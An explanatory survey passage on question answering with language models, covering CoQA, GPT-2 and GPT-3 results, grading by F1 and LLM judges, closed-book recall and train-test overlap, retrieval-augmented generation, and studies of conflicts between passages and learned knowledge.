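Reddy and colleagues trained five systems on CoQA. The first column of scores below is F1 on the test set. The other two come from a separate development set, with questions split by whether the answer matches a span of the passage.

| System | Test F1 | Answer is a span | Answer is not a span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generator | 26.3 | 20.2 | 43.1 |
| Generator that can copy | 44.1 | 43.6 | 49.0 |
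| Span reader | 52.6 | 69.8 | 22.7 |
| Span reader with added "yes" and "no" | 65.4 | 71.0 | 59.4 |
| Span reader feeding a generator | 65.1 | 70.5 | 57.0 |
| Humans | 88.8 | 91.1 | 86.8 |

The plain generator tended to give answers that were frequent in the training data, whether or not they appeared in the passage. This worked when the right answer was "yes" (F1 of about 70) or "no" (60), but much less well when it was a number (15). The ability to copy raised the F1 for numbers to 49.

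The span reader had the opposite weakness. To fix it, the researchers added the words "yes" and "no" to the end of every passage so that the reader could select them, which raised its test F1 by almost 13 points. The last system used a span reader to pick out the evidence and a generator to rewrite it as an answer. Overall, it scored about the same as the span reader with "yes" and "no" added. Among answers that match no span, it scored lower on "yes" and "no" and on spans reworded to sound natural (32.3 against 37.6 for the reworded spans). It scored higher on counts (24.8 against 8.8) and on choices between options in the question (46.4 against 0). It also returned the evidence with the answer, so the user could trace even a bare "yes" to the text behind it.

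But CoQA was a weak test of writing. Yatskar (2018), in *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, calculated that a perfect span reader with separate handling for "yes", "no" and "unknown" could reach an F1 of 97.8, because most other edits to the spans change only a few words. He then trained a stronger span reader with that handling, and it scored 67.8 on the test set, above every system in the table. A high CoQA score therefore shows that a system can follow a conversation and find the evidence, but it is very little evidence that the system can compose an answer that goes beyond a span.

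### GPT-2 and GPT-3

By January 2019, five months after CoQA's release, the best system trained on it had an F1 of 82.8. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, without training it on any CoQA questions. They gave it the passage, the conversation so far and the marker "A:", and had it continue the text with the most probable token at each step. Its F1 on the development set was 55, about the same as the 54.7 of the span reader trained on CoQA. GPT-2 had apparently learned from predicting web text that an answer drawn from the document tends to follow such a marker.

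GPT-2's score on CoQA partly reflects shortcuts. It often answered a "who" question with some name from the passage, much as the span readers of 2017 matched answer types and keywords. Its training text also contained some of CoQA's passages, including about 15% of the news articles, and it scored about 3 points higher on those articles. Radford and colleagues estimated that this overlap added at most a point to the overall score. None of CoQA's questions or answers were in the training text.

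GPT-3, a model of the same general kind with 175 billion parameters, came much closer to human performance. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), its F1 on CoQA was 81.5 with no worked examples in the input, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. The examples did not change its weights. The F1 of systems that write their answers had risen from 26 to 85 in two years.

GPT-3 did far worse on two datasets whose answers are spans:

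| Dataset | No examples | Several examples | Best system trained on the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 81.5 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 59.5 | 69.8 | 93.0 |
| QuAC | 41.5 | 44.3 | 74.4 |

GPT-3's score of 59.5 on SQuAD 2.0 is poor, since a program that always abstains scores about 49. Compared with early trained systems, GPT-3 did worst on QuAC. QuAC's reference answers are long spans, and a correct reply in a few of the model's own words would overlap little with a 15-word reference. Some of the gap is therefore probably due to a difference in format, which F1 can't distinguish from a failure to understand the passage.

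### The same network in both roles

GPT-3 differed from the trained systems in size, training text and method, so the table above doesn't isolate the effect of writing answers instead of selecting them. *Choose Your QA Model Wisely* comes closer to doing so. Luo and colleagues turned each of two encoder-decoder language models, T5 and BART, into both a span reader and a generative reader. They trained the readers on six datasets, including SQuAD, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and tested them on those and six others. The answers in all twelve datasets are spans, so the comparison covers only questions that both kinds of reader can answer.

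When both kinds of reader used the complete network, the better one depended on the model. T5's generative reader scored higher than its extractive reader on the familiar datasets, 81.0 to 79.1. With BART, the extractive reader scored higher, 77.3 to 70.2, when each reader trained on one dataset at a time. After training on all six together, BART's generative reader was slightly ahead, 78.6 to 77.6, which suggests that it had needed more varied examples to learn the task.

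A span reader doesn't need a decoder, so the researchers also built span readers from the encoders alone and compared them with RoBERTa and ELECTRA, two relatives of BERT. These are the average F1 scores after training on all six datasets:

| Reader | Parameters | Familiar datasets | Unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 encoder, selecting | 335 million | 81.6 | 66.8 |
| T5, writing | 223 million | 81.2 | 63.7 |
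| BART encoder, selecting | 204 million | 79.1 | 64.1 |
| BART, writing | 406 million | 78.6 | 60.5 |
| ELECTRA, selecting | 334 million | 78.5 | 63.8 |
| RoBERTa, selecting | 354 million | 78.0 | 63.6 |

On familiar data, the extractive and generative versions of both T5 and BART score within half a point of each other, a difference too small to mean much. On unfamiliar data, the extractive versions score more than 3 points higher for both models. The T5 encoder's larger size may explain some of its lead, but BART's encoder scored higher with half as many parameters as the generative version.

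Results on the familiar datasets also depended on length, with span readers doing better when the question and passage together were under 600 words and generative readers doing better above that. The span readers had to process the longest inputs in pieces, which may explain part of the difference. On unfamiliar data, only T5's generative reader kept its advantage on long passages.

Generative readers also made spelling errors that span readers can't make, because span readers copy the answer from the passage. Asked which museum preserves the memory of a crime, T5 wrote "Katy Museum" where the passage had "Katyń Museum". Its vocabulary had no token for 94 of the 119 unusual characters in the test answers, so it tended to leave them out. On unfamiliar datasets, the generative T5 reader had an F1 of 59 for answers with unusual characters, compared with 85 for the T5 span reader. BART could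 represent all of these characters, but its generative reader still scored 5 points lower than its span reader. A misspelled name is easy to miss in a fluent sentence, though answers with unusual characters made up only about 2% of the test.

### Grading by shared words

A correct written answer may share no words with the reference. When CoQA's workers were asked whether Jenny liked her new room, one answered "yes" and another "she loved it". Scored against each other, these answers get an F1 of 0. CoQA reduces this problem with four reference answers for each test question. The workers who wrote the extra three tried to guess the original answer and saw it after each attempt, which raised human F1 by 5.4 points in a pilot. The human score of 88.8 therefore partly reflects practice at matching someone else's wording.

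When answers are full sentences, F1 can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. If the reference is "The bridge opened in 1891", the wrong answer "The bridge opened in 1894" scores 0.75, while the correct answer "1891" scores 0.4.

The longer answers that assistants write make the problem worse. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, compared several graders with human fact-checkers on 384 answers to trivia and search questions. The answers came from a larger set written by five systems, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. The table shows the average credit each grader wrongly gave or withheld, as a percentage of full credit, weighted to represent the larger set.

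| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| F1 | 6.9% | 66.6% |
| Checking whether the answer contains a reference | 5.8% | 28.4% |
| BEM, a model trained to recognize equivalent answers | 39.5% | 15.3% |
| Language model with the references, judging right or wrong | 2.7% | 19.8% |

### Language models as judges

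The last grader in the table is a language model acting as a judge. It receives the question, the reference answers and the new answer, and returns a verdict. It can recognize a paraphrase, but it also needs a rule for how complete an answer must be. *Judging the Judges* (2024) gives its human graders such a rule. If the reference is "December 20", "December" is wrong, but "December 20, in Paris" is right as long as the addition is not false.

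Judges are most reliable when there is little to interpret. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) found that on exam questions with whole-number answers, a judge agreed with a rule-based program in 99.3% of the cases that the program could grade. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found 98% to 100% agreement with a human annotator on short factual questions. Agreement was lower on legal questions in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), where the judge and the human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge rejected a correct answer, often because it was true but not specific enough. The human raters marked 72.0% of GPT-4o's answers correct, while the judge marked only 62.1% correct.

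Without a reference answer, a judge has to rely on its own knowledge. For 500 pairs, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 0.919 with a reference, 0.852 with background knowledge instead, and 0.645 with neither. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones, so guessing would give 0.5. The reference helps partly because a correct answer often just repeats it. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges without references gave generous ratings that changed from one run to the next.

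But a judge that relies on reference answers can reject correct answers when the references are incomplete. In the set that Feng and colleagues used, about 30% of the answers that the dataset's own labels marked wrong were factually correct. On 26 such answers from an earlier sample, judges given only the references gave an average score of about 0.3 out of 1, while judges given facts retrieved from Wikipedia gave between 0.65 and 0.78. Their own grader, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches a reference unless it contains a serious factual error, and checks other answers against retrieved facts. It withheld only 8.2% of the credit due to correct answers but gave 7.3% to wrong ones, more than the simple judge did. The simple judge was more accurate where the references were complete.

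Combining several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found that three judges together agreed with people better than they did individually. In *RUMBA* (2026), one of the two judges was mostly too strict, while the other tended to pass wrong answers. But in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models repeated 73 of 84 errors that one grading model had made with high confidence.

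Grading errors can also distort decisions about when a system should abstain. Feng and colleagues tested ways of adjusting a model's stated confidence to match how often past answers had been right. In a pilot with 141 answers, they first graded by exact match, which rejected 42% of the correct answers. As a result, the adjustments that looked best lowered confidence too far. Under a rule that withholds any answer below 80% confidence, these adjustments withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 than the model's unadjusted confidence did, but only 8 more wrong ones. On a new set of questions, the adjustments again did harm, but the effect was small enough to be due to chance.

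## Answering from learned knowledge alone (2019–2020)

A system that is given a passage may take its answer from that passage, so a correct answer is weak evidence of what the system learned in training. Asking the question without the passage tests what is stored in the model's weights. The first large experiments of this kind used models that could not yet write answers.

### Filling in the blank

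BERT restores hidden words, so Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, tested it with gaps instead of questions. They started from facts stored as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, born in, Florence. A hand-written template turned each fact into a sentence like "Dante was born in ___", and the model ranked about 21,000 words as candidates for the blank. They counted the model as knowing the fact if the right word came first. Their test, LAMA (short for Language Model Analysis), took facts from four places:

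| Source | Facts | BERT's first choice was right |
|---|---|---|
| Google-RE: places and dates of birth, places of death | 5,527 | 10.5% |
| T-REx: 41 relations from the database Wikidata | 34,039 | 32.3% |
| ConceptNet: common sense, such as "Ravens can ___" | 11,458 | 19.2% |
| SQuAD questions reworded as statements | 305 | 17.4% |

These are the scores of the larger of two BERT models, which had not been trained on the task. They were high enough to surprise people, but 32.3% on T-REx overstates how many individual facts BERT had learned, because a program that always gave the most frequent answer for each relation would have scored 22.0%. BERT did best where each subject has its own answer, as with capital cities (74.5%), and it almost never gave the right date of birth (1.4%).

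Its wrong answers were usually of the right type. For the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, it ranked Rome just ahead of the correct answer, Florence. For the developer of the programming kit JDK, it chose IBM, and the correct answer, Oracle, wasn't among its top five.

A LAMA score can be too low because a model may fail to produce a fact with one template but produce it with another. According to *How to Query Language Models?* (2021), trying various wordings raised BERT's scores significantly. The score can also be too high. Petroni and colleagues themselves warned that BERT might have learned which words tend to occur together without "understanding" the sentences that state the fact. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) tested this by inserting "not" into the statements, or by putting a misleading word in front of statements that BERT had completed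 correctly. One example was "Talk? Birds can ___", which would not confuse a person who knows that birds can fly. BERT's accuracy fell steeply with such changes, according to *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of this research.

LAMA also allowed only one-word answers. Testing whether a model could answer ordinary questions required a model that writes.

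### GPT-2's most confident answers

The questions came from *Natural Questions*, a dataset released the same year, for which Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) collected real, anonymized Google searches. An annotator saw each question with a Wikipedia page from the top five search results and marked a long answer (usually a paragraph) and a short answer (usually a name or other entity) if the page had them. The training set has 307,373 questions. For tests without the page, researchers keep only the questions with a short answer of up to five tokens.

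Alec Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 some example questions with answers, to show it the format, and then a new question. It got 4.1% right by exact match, about five times as many as their smallest model, which did no better than a program giving the most common answer to each type of question ("who", "where" and so on). Systems that searched for a document and selected a span from it scored between 30% and 50%. GPT-2 was at a disadvantage because the researchers had removed all Wikipedia pages from its training text, so it had to learn the facts from other sources. Radford himself tried 100 of the questions from memory and got 14 right, or 17 by his own more generous count.

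The more important result was about confidence. On the 1% of questions where GPT-2 gave its answer the highest probability, it was right 63.1% of the time. It follows that it was right on only about 3.5% of the rest. The paper lists the 30 most confident answers, including these:

| Question (as typed) | GPT-2's answer | Probability | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the book the origin of species? | Charles Darwin | 83.4% | Right |
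| Who took the first steps on the moon in 1969? | Neil Armstrong | 66.8% | Right |
| Largest state in the us by land mass? | California | 59.2% | Wrong |
| What us state forms the western boundary of montana? | Montana | 52.3% | Wrong |
| Who plays ser davos in game of thrones? | Peter Dinklage | 52.1% | Wrong |
| Who appoints the chair of the federal reserve system? | Janet Yellen | 51.5% | Wrong |
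| Who proposed evolution in 1859 as the basis of biological development? | Charles Darwin | 45.7% | Right |

"Charles Darwin" and "California" are both short, well-formed answers of the right type, and nothing in the wording suggests that "California" is much less reliable. (The largest state is Alaska.) The wrong answers are also closely related to their questions. Dinklage is in *Game of Thrones*, and Yellen had chaired the Federal Reserve.

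GPT-2's probabilities are a better guide than its wording to whether an answer is right. Of the 30 answers listed, 10 of the 11 with a probability above 60% were right, compared with only 12 of the 19 below 60%. The average probability was 59%, so a well-calibrated system should get about 18 right, and GPT-2 got 22. Radford and colleagues describe the probabilities as well calibrated, and with only 30 answers, this difference is not a strong reason to doubt that description.

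But calibration could not make GPT-2 useful. Keeping only its answers to the 1% of questions where its confidence was highest would have removed nearly all its errors, along with about 85% of its correct answers. More than a third of the remaining answers would still have been wrong.

### Training T5 to answer with no text

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) called the task closed-book question answering, comparing it to an exam for which the student must memorize the material beforehand. They used T5, the encoder-decoder model that later served as both a span reader and a generative reader. T5 first learns from web text by restoring missing stretches of words. Given "President Franklin ___ born ___ January 1882", it has to supply "D. Roosevelt was" and "in". Roberts and colleagues then trained it on questions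 paired with their answers, without any of the documents that came with the datasets. For the input "When was Franklin D. Roosevelt born?", the target was "1882".

Besides Natural Questions, they used WebQuestions, a smaller set of search questions whose answers are entries in the database Freebase, and TriviaQA. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built *TriviaQA* from 95,956 questions and answers on 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, and searched for supporting documents only afterwards. The wording of its questions therefore doesn't come from a passage, as it can in SQuAD, and the questions often contain several clues. One asks which acclaimed 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War (*The Guns of Navarone*).

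These are the exact-match scores:

| T5 parameters | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 25.9 | 27.9 | 29.1 |
| 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 35.9 |
| 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 43.4 |
| 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 50.1 |
| 11 billion, with extra practice on names and dates | 34.8 | 40.8 | 60.5 |

Every increase in size improved scores, though far more on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions, where fifty times as many parameters added less than 7 points. The last row shows T5 after another 100,000 training steps of filling in names and dates hidden in Wikipedia sentences. A closely related T5 model trained on the same sentences, but with the gaps placed at random, did not improve significantly. What a model can recall therefore depends on the training task as well as the text. Without looking anything up, T5 came within 7 points of the best open-book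 system in the comparison, which scored 41.5 on Natural Questions.

Exact match is a harsh grader for a model that chooses its own words, so Roberts and colleagues checked by hand 150 Natural Questions answers that it had marked wrong:

| Verdict | Share | Question | Reference | T5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Really wrong | 62.0% | What the Ghost of Christmas Present sprinkles from his torch | warmth | confetti |
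| Right, worded differently | 13.3% | Who plays Red in *Orange Is the New Black* | Kate Mulgrew | Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew |
| Right, but missing from the references | 13.3% | Where the US launches space shuttles from | Florida | Kennedy LC39B |
| No fixed answer without a date or article | 11.3% | Who is the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland | Karen Bradley | James Brokenshire |

Correcting for these cases and dropping the questions with no fixed answer raised the score to 57.8. The check covered only answers already marked wrong, so it could only raise the score, but a correction this large means the published closed-book scores were much too low.

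The answers that were actually wrong were the bigger worry, because they could look plausible. "Confetti", for example, is something one might sprinkle. Roberts and colleagues wrote that T5 "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure" and that, unlike an open-book system, it gives no indication of what information it used. They also pointed out that training can't guarantee that a model learns a particular fact, and that nobody could directly update or remove a fact afterwards.

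### GPT-3 without any question training

T5 had trained on tens of thousands of questions from the same datasets. GPT-3 had not, and at most it saw some worked examples in its input. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports these closed-book scores, with an open-book system for comparison:

| System | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no examples | 14.6 | 14.4 | 64.3 |
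| GPT-3, one example | 23.0 | 25.3 | 68.0 |
| GPT-3, several examples | 29.9 | 41.5 | 71.2 |
| RAG, which retrieves Wikipedia passages and trained on each dataset | 44.5 | 45.5 | 68.0 |

On TriviaQA, GPT-3 beat T5 with no examples and matched the retrieval system with one. On Natural Questions, it scored well below both. The paper suggests that those questions require very fine-grained Wikipedia knowledge, which GPT-3 may not have learned.

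A few examples in the prompt doubled GPT-3's score on Natural Questions and almost tripled it on WebQuestions. The examples left the weights unchanged and did not contain the answers to the test questions, so GPT-3 must have had much of this knowledge already. They could, however, show the expected form of an answer. A closed-book score therefore depends on how well a model's answers match the form the grading requires, as LAMA's scores depended on the template.

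GPT-3's scores rose smoothly with model size, and *Scaling Language Models* (2021) found the same in another family of models. With one example, Natural Questions accuracy rose from 0.1% at 44 million parameters to 10.8% at 7.1 billion and 20.1% for Gopher, the largest at 280 billion. Size didn't fully explain differences between families, however, as Gopher still scored below GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The researchers suspected this was because GPT-3's training text had included about 50% more Wikipedia examples. Gopher also tended to add extra information to its answers, which made many correct ones fail exact match. *LLaMA* (2023) reported that a model with 13 billion parameters was competitive with GPT-3 on both Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

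### Questions the model had already seen

T5 could have learned some answers from the training questions, so a right answer in these results does not necessarily show knowledge from general training text. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) compared the test questions of the three datasets with their training questions. No question appears word for word in both. But three annotators checked 1,000 test questions from each dataset for paraphrases with the same answer among the training questions, and found them for 32.5% in Natural Questions, 33.6% in TriviaQA and 27.5% in WebQuestions. For example, the test question "who played pink in pink floyd the wall" matches the training question "who played pink in the movie the wall". In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two.

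Answers repeat even more often. In Natural Questions, 63.6% of test questions have an answer that also belongs to some training question. Lewis and colleagues therefore split the test scores:

| System, on Natural Questions | All | Question repeated | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion, closed-book | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, closed-book | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
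| Copying the answer of the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, open-book | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |

This T5 had the extra practice on names and dates and had also trained on the development questions, which added about 10% more data. The third system has only its list of training questions to draw on, yet it did as well as BART. By these figures, about two thirds of T5's correct answers were to questions it had in effect seen before.

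The last column, too, measures more than learned knowledge. Common answers, such as countries and famous people, are likely to appear in training, so the remaining questions have rarer answers and are harder for every system. The open-book system, which could look up the answers, also lost more than half its score between the second column and the last, but T5 fell much further, from 77.2 to 9.4. On WebQuestions, T5 still scored 22.0 when neither the question nor the answer was repeated from question training, so it clearly could recall some facts that this training had not taught it.

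GPT-3 was not fine-tuned on these question sets, so this objection doesn't apply to it in the same form. But TriviaQA's questions came from public websites, so GPT-3's web training data could have included some of them.

Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, tested BART on SQuAD without its passages because only about 1% of SQuAD's test questions repeat a training question. BART scored 1.5%, against 23% to 30% on the three usual datasets. Part of the drop is due to SQuAD itself, whose questions were written for someone looking at a particular paragraph and may make little sense without it. LAMA had included only 305 SQuAD questions, chosen because they made sense on their own and had one-word answers.

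They next trained BART further on SQuAD's passages, then hid the answers in those passages to see whether it could restore them. It restored 87.3% of the answers after training on 20 passages, 34.3% after 1,094, and only 3.9% after 6,020. Even with few enough passages for BART to retain most of the answers, it failed most of the questions about them, which shows that a model can reproduce a sentence without being able to use it to answer a question.

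### Models with known training text

None of these studies could check a question against all of the model's training data. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) did this for nanochat, a family of small language models trained on a public collection of 97 million educational web documents. For each question in Natural Questions and SQuAD, a keyword search retrieved 100 documents from the collection, and a program kept those that contained the reference answer. But a document can contain the reference answer without answering the question. For the question of whom Justin Bieber's "Love Yourself" is about, the reference answer is "Rihanna", and the search found her name in a document about Icelandic musicians. *NanoKnow* therefore used a second language model to check whether the text around each match answered the question.

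By this method, the training text contains the answers to 66.2% of the Natural Questions and 70.9% of the SQuAD questions. The labels seem sound, because one of the models scored only 0.8% and 1.5% on the remaining questions without a passage. A language model judged the models' answers to the questions that the training text does cover, with the following results. The ranges cover different versions of each model size.

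| Parameters | Natural Questions, no passage | Natural Questions, with a training passage | SQuAD, no passage | SQuAD, with its original passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 561 million | 0.5–1.4% | 1.6–2.3% | 0.2–1.1% | 4.0–8.1% |
| 1.9 billion | 22.4–22.6% | 47.6–49.2% | 16.9–17.3% | 73.6–74.0% |
| 2.2 billion | 27.1–28.3% | 52.2–52.8% | 21.0–22.8% | 74.9–77.9% |

Even the largest of these models, which are tiny by 2026 standards, could answer little more than a quarter of the Natural Questions whose answers were in its training text. Showing it a relevant part of that text again roughly doubled its accuracy. A small model therefore can't be expected to answer a question correctly just because the answer was in its training data.

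Gu and colleagues conclude that the smallest models lack the capacity to memorize. That may be true, but those models also failed over 90% of SQuAD questions even when given the original passage, so they evidently struggled to answer questions at all. T5 with 220 million parameters had scored 25.9 on Natural Questions after training on question answering, though much of that score probably came from overlap between the training and test questions.

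Without a passage, the larger models were more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in more than 50 of the retrieved documents as on those whose answers appeared in one to five, since rare facts are harder for a model to learn and recall. When the models were given a passage, their accuracy rose less steeply with frequency, especially on SQuAD.

Learned knowledge seemed to help even when the model had the passage. On SQuAD with its original passages, the two larger models scored 4 to 6 percentage points higher on questions whose answers were in the training text than on the others. By exact match, the gap was 10 to 13 points. Some of this gap may arise because a question counts as answered in the training text only if the reference answer appears there word for word. That favors short, conventional answers, which are easier to match in any test.

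Irrelevant passages can also lower a model's accuracy. When Gu and colleagues gave a model with 1.9 billion parameters only an irrelevant passage, its accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 22.6% with no passage to 19.4%. With the right passage it scored 49.2%, but placing four irrelevant passages between the right one and the question lowered its score to 37.8%.

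## Giving the model documents again (2020 onward)

When Gu and colleagues gave small models a relevant page from the text they were trained on, accuracy roughly doubled. But a user's question rarely comes with the right page, so a system has to find one. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches passages for the question, and a generative model writes an answer with those passages in its input. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and a working system. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini do much the same when they search the web before answering.

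### How the system answers a question

The researchers first cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A version of BERT turned every passage into a list of numbers, and they stored these lists in an index. The system then answers a question in five steps:

1. A second version of BERT turns the question into a list of numbers of the same length.
2. The search program scores passages by the dot product of their lists with the question's list, and fetches the few with the highest scores (five or ten in training).
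3. The system turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, with the same formula that a span reader uses to turn start scores into probabilities.
4. BART reads the question together with one passage at a time and gives each candidate answer a probability.
5. The system multiplies each probability by the weight of its passage and adds up the results.

As a formula, with the sum running over the fetched passages:

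P(answer | question) = Σ weight of passage × P(answer | question, passage)

Suppose the question is when the invented Ostrey Bridge opened, and the search returns three passages. The numbers are invented too.

| Passage | Weight | Probability of "1891" | Probability of "1894" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A history of the bridge | 0.6 | 70% | 10% |
| The county's roads | 0.3 | 20% | 50% |
| A different bridge | 0.1 | 10% | 60% |
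| **Weighted total** | | **49%** | **27%** |

The system answers "1891", mainly because the passage with the most weight supports it. A second version adds up the probabilities at every token instead of once for the whole answer, so different parts of a sentence can draw on different passages.

Training used pairs of questions and answers, with no label for the passage that contains the answer. When a passage made the right answer more probable, training shifted weight toward it. Lewis and colleagues adjusted only the question encoder and BART, because changing the passage encoder would have meant recomputing 21 million lists. The search component's developers had already trained it to find passages with answers to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

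The system beat the best closed-book T5 on Natural Questions (44.5 to 36.6) with 626 million trainable parameters against T5's 11 billion. A system that used the same kind of search but selected a span as its answer scored 41.5. Good search mattered more than whether the system selected an answer or wrote one. When the researchers replaced the trained search with word matching, the score on a separate set of questions fell from 44.0 to 31.8.

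Retrieval also made it possible to update the system without retraining. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked who held each one. With a 2016 index, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with a 2018 index it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong year's index, it got 4% to 12% right. The weights were the same in every case, so most of these answers must have come from the retrieved passages.

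When none of the fetched passages contained the answer to a question in Natural Questions, the system was still right 11.8% of the time, while a span reader would have scored 0. Fetched passages and learned knowledge can also both contribute to a single title. When the system wrote about Ernest Hemingway, a passage that mentions *The Sun Also Rises* had a high weight at the start of that title, but the weights evened out after the first token. BART could finish the title without any passage. It could finish a false statement in the same way, and a reader could not tell from the output which completions were false.

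### Passages that contradict learned knowledge

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, tested whether a model's answers came from the passage or from its learned knowledge by making the two disagree. They took questions whose answer is a name, date or number and replaced every mention of that answer in the passage with another of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. A T5 reader given this passage still answered "Germany" when asked whom the country fought in World War I.

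They counted only questions that the reader had answered correctly from the original passage. Their main measure, the memorization ratio, is the number of original answers divided by the total number of original and replacement answers. If a reader gives the original answer 20 times, the replacement 50 times and something else 30 times, the ratio is 20/70, or about 29%.

The table shows the ratio for a T5 reader trained on Natural Questions with retrieved passages. The last column is for a reader also trained on altered passages, with the replacement as the correct answer.

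| Questions | Ordinary training | Altered passages added |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, from the training set | 29.5% | 2.6% |
| New questions, answer appeared in training | 27.1% | 1.9% |
| New questions, answer did not appear in training | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| NewsQA, questions about news articles | 9.3% | 0.6% |

The third row suggests that the reader was mostly repeating answers it had learned from training on questions, and much less often facts from its general training text. But larger models did worse, with the ratio rising from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion on the kinds of questions in the first two rows. For the largest models, it rose on the third kind as well.

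The quality of the search during training also mattered. Readers trained with less relevant passages relied more on memorized answers. This makes sense, because training on passages that often lack the answer doesn't teach a reader to rely on them. Training on altered passages corrected this. It raised exact match on ordinary new questions with unfamiliar answers from 32.9 to 40.0, but lowered it on the original training questions from 70.9 to 64.9.

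Span readers almost never returned the original answer, because it was no longer in the passage. They still gave wrong answers to at least 15% of the questions they had answered correctly before the change, usually by picking another span. The generative reader sometimes gave an answer that came from neither source. When the passage was changed to say that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the reader translated the phrase as "the oiled bird" (the correct translation is "the crazy chicken").

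Some of these errors may be due to the altered text. Human graders marked the intended answer in 82% of the altered passages, compared with 91% of the originals. *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (2024) reviews later studies that limit the finding further. One found that reader models with a good search component rely almost entirely on the passages. Another argued that language models may disregard crude substitutions because the resulting text is incoherent. Given coherent evidence both for and against a memorized answer, the models in that study tended to keep the answer.

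### Accepting a false passage

A reader that always follows the passage would have a perfect memorization ratio of zero, but it would also repeat every error in its documents. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested both whether models answer from memory instead of the document and whether they repeat the document's errors. They used 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, and asked each one without a document, then with the correct document, and then with altered versions of it. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and made changes to names that ranged from slight ("Bob Green" to "Rob Greene") to absurd ("Bob Green" to "Blob Lawnface").

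The first two columns cover cases where the model answered correctly without the document and the document was false. The last two cover cases where the model answered incorrectly without the document and the document was correct. The remaining answers matched neither the document nor the model's original answer.

| Model | Kept its right answer | Adopted the false one | Adopted the right answer | Kept its wrong one |
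|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% | 4.1% |

These assistants rarely kept a wrong answer when the document was right. Their main problem was accepting false documents, the opposite of what Longpre and colleagues had found three years earlier. Several differences in setup could explain this. T5 had been trained on specific answers with passages that were sometimes useless, whereas Wu and colleagues gave general-purpose assistants a single document and a standard prompt for answering from it.

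The two studies also differ on what counts as a correct answer, so no single policy could do well on both tests. Longpre and colleagues count "Taiwan" as correct because the passage supports it, while Wu and colleagues count a false answer as an error even if it matches the document.

Models were less likely to adopt a document's value the further it was from the answer they gave without the document. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, while the reference answer was 30 mg. GPT-4o kept its answer of 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg, but answered 45 mg when the document gave 45 mg. A human reader would also be less likely to catch the 45 mg error, because it is more plausible.

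Models also followed the document more often when they had given their own answer a low probability. This is sensible in general, but it makes them most likely to repeat a document's errors about obscure facts, which users are also least able to check. Adding four related documents made GPT-4o and Claude Opus less likely to adopt the false answer, but it also lowered their overall accuracy because they more often gave an answer that matched neither source.

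### Documents that lack the answer

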